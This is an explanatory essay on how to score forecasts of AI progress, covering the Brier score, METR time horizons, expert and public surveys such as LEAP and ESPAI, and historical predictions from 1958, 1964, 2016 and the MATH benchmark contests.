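# Forecasting AI developments that outsiders do not expect, two, five and ten years ahead

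## What counts as a forecast that outsiders do not expect, and how it is scored

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do and what will follow from it. Scientists have made such estimates since the 1950s, and companies and governments now plan around them. Forecasters disagree a great deal. In one recurring disagreement, some of the people who build or closely study AI expect changes within a few years that the public, most professionals and even good general forecasters do not. These insiders have sometimes seen something real that others missed and sometimes been wrong about their own field. Determining which is the case requires a written forecast, a record of what everyone else expected on the same day, and a way to score them.

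A forecast states an event, a date and a probability. "There is a 40% chance of this event by the end of 2028" is a forecast if the forecaster has also said what would count as the event. "AI will change medicine" is only an opinion, because it has no date by which it could be shown to be false. A forecast's horizon is the time between the day someone makes it and the day its outcome is settled. A short horizon is about two years, a medium one five and a long one ten.

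Insiders are people who build or closely study frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. Outsiders are everyone else, including both surgeons and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, usually on politics and economics).

### Asking both groups the same question

The expectation gap is the difference between insiders' and outsiders' answers to the same forecasting question. To measure it, someone has to ask both groups in the same words before the outcome is known, and record their answers. Without that record, an insider's later claim that nobody else expected the event means little.

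*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives a clear example from LEAP, the institute's repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked all three groups when an AI model would reach 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

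The word "median" refers to two things in that result. Each respondent names the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened, which is the median of their own forecast. The institute then takes the middle answer within each group, so that a few extreme answers do not have much effect on the result. Two groups with the same median can still disagree about how likely an early date is, because the median does not measure spread.

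The experts' and the public's forecasts are seven years apart on this question. But the superforecasters, who are outsiders by the definition above, expected the event to happen two years earlier than the experts did. This may be partly because LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists and industry leaders, so the group is wider than "insiders". We can only learn the order of the three groups' forecasts by asking each group.

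The size of a gap also depends on how far ahead the question looks. In the same survey, the institute asked how long a task AI would complete at 80% success by the end of 2026. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Experts gave a median of 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. These forecasts, which looked eight months ahead, were within half an hour of each other, while the same groups' forecasts of when AI would reach the eight-hour mark were years apart.

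Many of the gaps between experts and the public that make headlines concern broad judgments that can't be scored. In the same LEAP survey, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years. A 2024 Pew Research survey found a wider split over jobs, with 73% of AI experts and 23% of US adults expecting AI to be beneficial. PC Gamer, in *'AI experts' disagree with the public about whether it's a good thing*, pointed out that Pew's experts were authors and presenters at AI conferences, who have an obvious reason to think well of their own work. The objection is fair, and such a survey can't settle it because no outcome would prove "somewhat positive" wrong. Self-interest can bias a dated forecast just as easily, but that forecast can be checked against the outcome when the date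 arrives.

Experts share some of the public's pessimism. In LEAP, 68.4% of experts expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 66.7% of the public.

### The Brier score

Once the date has passed, anyone can score the forecasts. The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and a person who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time.

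Suppose an insider gives some event a 40% chance and outsiders give it 5%.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Insider (40%) | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Outsiders (5%) | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |

If the event happens, neither the insider nor the outsiders score well, but the outsiders score much worse. If it does not happen, the outsiders score almost perfectly and the insider receives a moderate penalty.

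Which of the two was the better forecast to hold beforehand? That depends on the true probability, p. A forecaster who states the probability f can expect, on average, a score of

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term is the same for every forecaster because it comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. Only (f − p)² differs, so the forecaster whose number is closer to the true probability has the better expected score. The midpoint between the outsiders' 5% and the insider's 40% is 22.5%, so the insider does better only if the true probability is above that. At a true probability of 25%, for example, the insider is 15 points too high but still has the better expected score, because the outsiders are 20 points too low.

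A single outcome is weak evidence about whose probability was better. Suppose an insider gives an event a 40% chance and outsiders give it 5%. Even if 40% is exactly right, the event fails to happen six times in ten, and each time the outsiders get the better score. A hit is stronger evidence than a miss, because the event is eight times as likely under the insider's number as under the outsiders', while a non-event is only about 1.6 times as likely under the outsiders' number as under the insider's. But people retell hits and forget misses, so a famous correct prediction, picked from an unknown number of attempts, is much weaker evidence than the factor of eight suggests.

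Asking more questions makes it easier to tell whose forecasts are better. Suppose the insider gives each of ten unrelated events a 40% chance and the outsiders give each 5%. The insider gets the better total score if at least three of the events happen. The chance of that is 83% if the insider's probability is right and about 1% if the outsiders' is, so ten such questions would distinguish the two fairly well. But questions about AI are usually related, because a general speed-up in research or a slump in investment would affect many of the outcomes at once.

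A long record also lets us check a forecaster's calibration, meaning how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 events a 40% chance, about 40 of them will happen. Forecasters of advanced AI have few resolved forecasts to check in this way. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, and listed this lack among the field's main weaknesses.

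### The METR time horizon

Many current forecasts, including the LEAP question above, use the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes with a given success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff pay skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, which come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long they take. They then run the AI six times on each task, fit a curve for its chance of success against the human time, and find the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an AI can work unattended, and AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. GPT-3.5,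 the model behind the first ChatGPT, managed tasks of about 30 seconds. METR's latest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, was published on 20 November 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the update puts recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week and finds that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

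Faisal gives no success rate for that week, so it should not be compared directly with figures for 80% success, such as the 3 hours and 6 minutes that METR published in May for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Long tasks are also hard to measure. When METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours early in 2026, the 95% confidence interval ran from about 5 hours to 66. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR staff, including David Rein, warned on Twitter against taking such a noisy figure at face value. The November update added longer tasks, but most of the human completion times for them are estimates.

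Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the figures from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for an AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This matters for anyone who extends the line on METR's chart.

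Extending the trend line is still useful because it gives a baseline forecast, a simple rule such as "no change" or "the trend continues" against which to compare forecasters. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an example. In January 2026 the best model had a 50% METR time horizon of about five hours. The figure had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by December. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, suspected that the pace had picked up and set her median at 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours, and by 5 March, with ten months of the year left, she considered her forecast much too conservative. If the work week in the November figures is also a 50% result, it is at about the top of her range and twice the baseline.

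Insiders' forecasts are compared with a trend line as well as with the public's forecasts, because an insider who beats only the public may just have known about a trend the public had never seen. To show foresight, an insider also has to forecast more accurately than the trend line or correctly predict when the trend will change.

### Capability, adoption and effect

Forecasts about AI can concern capability (what a system can do), adoption (who uses it, and how much) or effect (what changes in the world). Sarma and colleagues divide them in nearly the same way, into technical capability, operational deployment and societal transformation. They attribute much of the apparent disagreement among forecasters to people mixing these up, but they also note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

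Whether a forecast is about what machines can do or about their use in the economy can move its date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines, it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues report that framing alone can shift an answer by 10 to 15 years, so the wording of the two questions may account for some of the 69-year gap, but not most of it.

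AI research now provides evidence of all three kinds. On capability, the METR time horizon is about a week, but METR's tasks are tidier than real work because they are self-contained and a computer can check the answers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents, working unaided, had a 46% success rate in October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results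 useful, though the newest models came closer than those from a year earlier.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor Ramez Naam tries to quantify this difference. He calculates from the companies' own data that AI reaches 80% success on real research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in OpenAI's favour for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates that extend METR's measure to newer models are 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six to nine hours, which is about the level LEAP's median expert expected in 2030. A forecast of "eight hours by the end of 2026" might therefore be right, or nearly so, on METR's kind of task and wrong by a factor of 30 on the work people actually give AI. Naam concludes that the charts mislead. A milder reading is that they measure something narrower than most readers suppose, and METR itself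 warns that an eight-hour result does not mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's job.

People have adopted AI before it has become reliable. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, 62% more than in September. People evidently find a tool worth having even when it fails at half of the longer tasks, so a forecaster who waits for near-perfect capability before predicting wide use will predict it too late.

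Forecasts about effects are the hardest to settle, because people can agree that something changed and still dispute the cause. METR examined Anthropic's internal records and estimated that the company's own index of AI capability had risen 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR judged that, by October 2026, research done with AI's help probably accounted for most of the acceleration. But the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. A forecast that the index would speed up has come true, but one that named AI as the reason is still in dispute.

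## Ten-year forecasts that can now be checked: 1958, 1964 and 2016

Two of AI's founders published four ten-year predictions in 1958, RAND collected a much larger set from experts in 1964, and AI researchers gave ten-year forecasts in a 2016 survey that came due in 2026. Comparing these forecasts with what happened gives some idea of how far, and in which direction, well-informed people err when they look ten years ahead.

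### Simon and Newell's four predictions

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, a professor at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, gave a speech to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had written it with Allen Newell, who worked at Carnegie and at RAND. With the programmer Cliff Shaw, they had recently built the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in elementary logic. They expected its method, using rules of thumb to search for a solution, to work for most of what people do with their minds. The speech was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), which predicted that four things would happen within ten years.

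| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open question in algebra, in 1996 |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date |
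| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or statements about them | Has not happened |

Only the chess prediction came true on a clear date, and it was 30 years late. Whether and when the theorem prediction came true depends on what counts as an important theorem. Mathematicians used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem in 1976, but they devised the argument themselves and used the machine to check the cases. The Robbins conjecture fits the prediction better because a program found the proof, though few mathematicians would have called the result a major one. By 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians agreed were important. Programs have composed music since the 1950s, and by the 1990s one could write pieces in the style of Bach that some listeners thought were his, but critics never agreed on the value of such music.

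Outsiders heavily criticised Simon and Newell's speech, according to Gigerenzer and Goldstein's book chapter on Simon. The critics included psychologists and mathematicians, among them Richard Bellman, who introduced the optimisation method called dynamic programming. They were right about the four predictions as worded. Neither side gave probabilities, but if Simon and Newell's "will" means 100%, each failed prediction gets the worst possible Brier score.

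Where we can date the outcome, the predicted event took about 40 years instead of ten. A forecaster who concluded in 1967 that computers would never play championship chess would also have been wrong, but nobody would have known for another 30 years. Simon and Newell had also predicted that machines would "in a visible future" handle the whole range of problems to which people apply their minds. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) described the world as still some distance from this about 60 years later. ChatGPT came out two and a half years after that post, and the assessment soon became dated.

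### The 1964 RAND study and the Delphi procedure

Simon and Newell were two colleagues who shared a theory. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, relied instead on panels of experts from many fields, and on a procedure that RAND had developed to keep such experts from simply following the most senior or most eloquent person in the room. It is known as Delphi, and it works in rounds:

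1. The organisers write to each expert separately and ask which developments to expect. The experts do not know who else is taking part.
2. The organisers combine the replies into one list and ask every expert when each development is likely to happen.
3. They work out the group's median date and the range that holds the middle half of the answers. They send both back, and ask anyone outside that range to move their answer or give a reason for it.
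4. They summarise the reasons without names, send them round, and ask for dates again. The median of the last round is the group's forecast.

The procedure gives a lone dissenter with a good argument a fair hearing. But the answers usually converge from round to round, which can happen because people have learned something or because they dislike standing apart. The final spread therefore shows how much the experts agree, not how accurate they are. More rounds will not remove a mistaken assumption that all of them share.

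The panel on automation did well on storing and finding information. It expected computers to look up legal material by the late 1970s, and the Lexis service opened to American lawyers in 1973. The panel did much worse on language and reasoning. It expected grammatical machine translation in the 1970s, but in 1966 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators. The technology became good enough for everyday use only in the 2010s. The panel also expected that, around 1990, a machine would be able to read an ordinary IQ test and score above 150. No machine could understand the questions then, and the first that could work through both the words and diagrams of such a test as printed appeared in the 2020s.

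The panel also forecast that office automation would displace a quarter of the workforce by the mid-1970s. The experts were roughly right about adoption, since computers did spread through offices in those years, but they were wrong about the effect on employment. The number of office workers in the United States kept rising.

RAND's own review of the study, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020), reports that 82 authorities took part and that many of their predictions came true, with artificial organs and oral contraceptives as examples. This grading is generous, because the contraceptive pill had been on sale in the United States since 1960, and a prediction can count as correct even if it comes true 40 years after its date. Simon and Newell's chess prediction would also count as correct by that standard.

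### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is better suited to scoring because its organisers asked for probabilities as well as dates. In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, wrote to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. About 21% of them, 352 people, replied.

Grace asked when each of 32 tasks, from folding laundry to winning at poker, would become feasible for AI. The grading depends a good deal on the definition of "feasible". Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' paper on the later rounds, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, counts a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to, whether or not any lab does.

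In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Scott Alexander graded the list by comparing each task's median date with the year AI first managed it. The table gives the 16 tasks that AI had managed by then or whose median date had passed.

| Task | 2016 median | Achieved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 | On time |
| Sort unfamiliar objects into classes | 2020.5 | 2021 | On time |
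| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | On time |
| Learn to sort lists longer than any in training | 2021 | 2022 | A year late |
| Answer easily searched factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2022 | A year late |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2020 | Not by 2023 | Late |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | Not by 2023 | Late |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 2021 | Not by 2023 | Late |
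| Fold laundry as well as people do | 2021.5 | Not by 2023 | Late |
| Handle telephone banking as well as a human | 2022 | Not by 2023 | Late |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2021 | 5 years early |
| Turn a video into a new video from another angle | 2026 | 2021 | 5 years early |
| Transcribe speech in many accents as well as a human | 2026 | 2022 | 4 years early |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2022 | 4 years early |
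| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2022 | 4 years early |
| Explain an AI's moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2022 | 4 years early |

Alexander counted six tasks that AI achieved earlier than the experts had predicted in 2016 and six that it achieved later, though the dates in his table give seven later ones. He judged that the experts had got the pace of progress "just right". Only Angry Birds fell outside their 90% range. He was particularly struck that they had predicted the exact year for the history essay.

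But all six early tasks had a median of 2026, and all the others in the table had medians of 2023 or before. This is partly because Alexander was grading in 2023, when a task with a 2026 median could be counted only if it had happened early. We can now use all 28 tasks with medians up to 2026. If the medians were accurate, about half of the tasks should have happened by their median dates.

The experts' median forecast for 13 of the 28 tasks fell between 2019 and 2024. Three of these were achieved on time. A fourth was translating as well as a fluent amateur, which was forecast for 2023, and language models reached that level at about that time. A fifth may be recognising a new object from a single labelled photograph, which was forecast for 2024. Another task forecast for 2024 was beating the best Go players after training on only as many games as a professional plays, and nobody appears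 to have built a program that does this. Since only four or five of the 13 were achieved on time, the experts were somewhat too optimistic about the tasks they thought easiest.

The other 15 had a median of exactly 2026, and six had happened by the end of 2022. Two more have clearly or probably happened since: speech generators read a passage aloud in a voice that listeners take for a person's, and music generators can imitate a particular singer closely. Alexander lists Atari as not achieved, although in 2020 Google's DeepMind published Agent57, a program that beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari test set. Eight of the 15 therefore happened by their date, or nine if we count Atari. The remaining six are hard to grade without a staged test: writing a Top 40 hit, learning a language from subtitled films, playing any new game after ten minutes, winning a 5-kilometre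 race on two legs, assembling any Lego set, and working out the physics of a virtual world. The ten-year medians were therefore close to right, and if anything slightly late.

The largest errors were in the longer-range forecasts. The experts expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, in 2051, and to prove theorems fit for the best journals in 2066. AI systems can already do both. Alexander's favourable verdict still holds for tasks that the experts placed about ten years away, but not for the tasks they thought easy, which tended to come late, or for the mathematics they thought hardest, which came decades early.

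Some of the late tasks may have been feasible by their forecast dates. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached StarCraft's highest league in 2019, though it received its information through a special interface and the survey's task requires playing from video of the screen. Labs then largely moved on from video games to language. Leading labs have had little reason to spend a year on Angry Birds, so the lack of a winning program does not show that the task was infeasible.

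The results also do not show that insiders forecast better than outsiders. Alexander doubts that journalists, technology executives or history teachers would have predicted that AI would be writing school essays by 2023. He may well be right, but nobody asked them in 2016.

### The same questions in 2022

Grace repeated the survey with the same questions in the summer of 2022, and 738 researchers responded. Alexander found their forecasts much worse than the first group's. Nine tasks came earlier than the new respondents expected and none came later, and eight of the nine fell outside their 90% range. The respondents did not expect AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series until 2027, although a program called Pluribus had beaten professional players, including a World Series champion, in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges ruled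 that it could do five more of the tasks, which the respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

The count of nine to none is weaker evidence than it looks, because the earliest median in the 2022 survey was 2024 and no task could have been late when Alexander graded it in 2023. The errors about tasks that AI had already mastered are harder to excuse, and they suggest that many respondents did not follow areas of AI outside their own.

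Alexander's explanation is that people answer such questions with a number of years that sounds reasonable. He cites Platt's law, Charles Platt's observation that forecasts of transformative AI always put it about 30 years away. If experts had held firm views about dates, only real news would have changed those dates between 2016 and 2022. If they had only been giving a number of years that felt right, the dates would have moved six years later. The median task's date moved three years later. The 2016 answers also fit this explanation, since almost half of the medians fell exactly ten years ahead. If so, the 2016 survey succeeded partly by luck, because "a few years" and "ten years" happened to be about right for many tasks in 2016 but were too long by 2022.

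The 2022 respondents did, however, correct most of the two largest errors in the earlier survey. They moved the forecast for the Putnam contest from 2051 to 2027 and for publishable theorems from 2066 to 2037. They were better at forecasting what AI would do within five years than what language models would do within months.

### The date for human-level AI

ESPAI is best known for asking a broader question: when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Its organisers ask other respondents when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reaches 50%.

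| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2022 date for tasks comes from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). Later papers give 2060 instead, and the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) attributes the difference to small changes in the code and data cleaning. AI Impacts' report on the latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, 21 months after the researchers had answered. The dates in the table's last row come from an account of that report by the Hungarian business site Portfolio (2026).

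The forecast date for tasks moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024. Since eight years also passed, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. Most of the change came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4. Grace's team also widened the survey from two publication venues to six in that period, but that does not seem to explain the change, because they found that researchers from the old and new venues had similar opinions.

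Experts' dates for high-level machine intelligence have moved later and then earlier again. Experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gave it an even chance of arriving around 2040 to 2050. ESPAI's 2016 respondents gave later dates, but by the end of 2024 their successors had returned to the earlier range. The surveys differ in wording and in whom they asked, so they don't show that any one person changed their mind, but 2042 was already within the range experts gave in 2012 and 2013.

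#### Tasks and occupations

An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in all four surveys it is more than half a century later. Both questions include an instruction to think about feasibility, not adoption, so employers' slowness to install the machines should not affect the answers. Some respondents may still have read the question about occupations as requiring employers to install them.

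Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the difference, but they point out that the two questions are asked in different contexts. People who answer about occupations first give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated. They therefore have a hard case in mind before they reach "all occupations". People who answer about tasks skip these steps, and the organisers tell them to assume that science continues without major disruption. Thinking of concrete cases might make a forecast more realistic, or it might only draw attention to obstacles. We can't tell from the survey which is true, and nobody can check the forecasts for decades.

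#### Asking for a year or for a probability

Grace's team also worded every question about dates in two ways and gave each respondent only one version. Half named the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The team assigned the versions at random, so the two halves should have agreed.

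The two ways of asking produced different forecasts in the 2023 survey. People who named years gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance within 17 years, while those who gave probabilities reached an even chance only after 34. Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis for AI Impacts, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), shows the same difference in the raw answers. The median person asked for a year put the 50% point 20 years away, while the median person asked for the probability within 20 years said 30%.

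For occupations the disagreement is even larger. The median respondent who named years put the 50% point 70 years away. Those who gave a probability for the next 50 years said 10%. Grace's team do not know which form of question is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. A headline date such as 2047 therefore combines two sets of answers that differ by a factor of two.

#### Turning the answers into one date

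Each respondent supplies three points, for instance 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. To combine people who answered about different years, Grace's team fit a smooth curve to each person's points. They use the gamma distribution, which allows for a long tail of late dates. If Fᵢ(t) is person i's fitted probability that the event has happened by year t, the group's forecast is the plain average over all n people:

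F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

Adamczewski questioned each step. A gamma curve has two parameters, so it can't in general pass through three points, and the fitting method sometimes matches two of them and ignores the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curve with a more flexible one that passes through all three points, but this made little difference to the group's result.

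The method of averaging the curves matters more. Suppose five experts give an event chances of 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90% by some year. The mean is about 32% and the median is 5%. ESPAI's respondents are often split like this, especially about occupations. In the occupation forecasts for some years, Adamczewski found one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. When he averaged these forecasts in the original way, the result did not reach 80% until the year 2843, because a minority of doubters holds the mean down for centuries. He preferred the median, though he said he had very low confidence that it was an improvement.

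He also merged the forecasts for tasks and occupations into one. With these changes, the 2023 survey answers imply a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. His 50% date is 26 years later than the 2047 date published for tasks from the same answers. This gap is larger than the change in the tasks date between 2016 and 2024.

There is a case for quoting 2073 instead of 2047, because journalists and researchers have reported 2047 far more often than the date for occupations, and leaving out half of the evidence is misleading. But 2073 comes from merging two inconsistent sets of answers and follows from neither. Adamczewski advises against quoting any single year. He prefers a range, together with a measure of how far experts disagree. On automation by 2048, a quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance and another quarter gave more than 60%. The change from one survey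 to the next is more trustworthy than any of the dates, because Grace's team kept the wording and method almost the same.

#### Who answered, and who did not

For the latest round, AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, according to Portfolio. It analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. A low response rate raises the risk that the people who reply differ from those who don't. As precautions in the 2023 round, the organisers paid respondents, kept the invitation vague about the subject and compared the people who replied with those who did not, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. AI Impacts says a rate of about 10% is usual for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations.

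The comparison showed that researchers with a first degree from Asia were less likely than average to reply. Grace and colleagues found that those who did reply expected high-level machine intelligence about 11 years sooner than the other respondents, so a perfectly representative sample would have given a somewhat earlier date.

AI Impacts' own researchers think its survey probably underrepresents staff at frontier labs, which is a larger problem for anyone who wants to know what insiders think. AI Impacts finds respondents through published papers, and the leading companies now publish less at the conferences and in the journal it uses. We cannot tell from the survey how their staff would have answered, but the heads of these companies expect much faster progress than the median expert in LEAP does. If their staff expect the same, then in December 2024 the people building the most capable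 systems would have given a date earlier than 2042. The 2042 estimate is also two years old and predates most of the recent rise in the METR time horizon.

### How accuracy falls over 25 years

None of these studies shows how accurate 20-year forecasts of AI are, because the ones that collected probabilities are too recent. The best evidence at that range comes from world politics. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments first identified superforecasters, had asked both specialists in each subject and experts in other fields which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change.

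The specialists did better on nuclear weapons but not on borders, even at short range. Accuracy fell as the horizon grew, and it fell faster on borders. One reason may be that a nuclear programme takes years and needs facilities and materials that a specialist can track, whereas a border can change within months of a political collapse that few people foresaw.

This suggests giving more weight to long-range forecasts by AI insiders if the same people beat informed outsiders on questions one or two years ahead. Even then, we should expect less accuracy than Tetlock's specialists achieved. His team chose things that rarely change, to give long-range forecasting a fair chance, so a forecaster who answered "no change" for almost every country would have been right nearly every time. "No change" has been a poor forecast of AI capability for most of the past decade.

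## Mathematics: Olympiad gold in 2025 and famous open problems in 2026

The 2016 survey's largest errors were about mathematics. Since 2021, forecasters have left a better record of their predictions about mathematics than about most other parts of AI. Mathematical tests have definite answers, so people could agree in advance on what to predict and had little to argue about afterwards. Their forecasts cover school contest problems, the International Mathematical Olympiad and some of the most famous open problems. At every level, AI succeeded earlier than most of them expected.

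### The MATH benchmark

In January 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, and his research group released MATH, a set of problems from contests for the best US high school mathematicians. The best AI model solved about 7% of them, while computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90%. According to the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, the group wrote that scores were rising only slowly as models got larger, and that substantial progress would need new algorithms. At least one person told the group that the dataset was pointless because the problems were far too hard for any model.

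*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes a contest that Steinhardt set up in August 2021 on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accurate probabilities. He asked forecasters to predict the best score any AI would have reached on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, and offered $5,000 in prizes per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
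|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, high school to professional level) | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (classifying images altered to mislead the AI) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The forecasters had given full probability distributions, and the results on MATH and MMLU both fell far into the upper tails. They had thought even a score of 20% on MATH was extremely unlikely.

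The MATH record came from Minerva, a language model that Google trained further on mathematical text and published on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. If the paper had come out a day later, the record would still have been about 7% and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too high. The forecasters' mistake was to give a jump almost no probability. One commenter on Steinhardt's post suggested looking at how fast scores had risen on earlier benchmarks after their release. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

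Steinhardt also considered whether his forecasters had done a poor job. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution they could enter. Eli Lifland, a participant with a good forecasting record, thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that this limit explained his miss on MMLU, but he did not think it explained his miss on MATH. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI, to forecast the MATH score in 2026. They could enter any distribution, and they gave only about a 25% chance to a score above 50.3%, which AI reached four years early.

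AI researchers would probably have done even worse. Steinhardt said in 2021 that the Hypermind forecasts for MATH seemed too optimistic to him, and he believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues did. No other researcher seems to have published a numerical forecast, so this comparison rests on his impression of what people said in conversation.

#### Steinhardt's own forecast

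In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own distributions for June 2023 and explained his reasoning. He scored them in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The result on MATH, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the result on MMLU, 86.4%, fell at the 66th, so he had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and underestimated it on MMLU.

For MATH, Steinhardt had extended past trends, but he had also listed ways to improve on Minerva, such as a larger model, more training on mathematical text or better step-by-step working, and estimated how many points each might add. He could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points. The actual gain was a little under 20, achieved by a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to write out its solutions line by line. Steinhardt had named most of the causes but had forgotten that larger models usually get more training data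 too.

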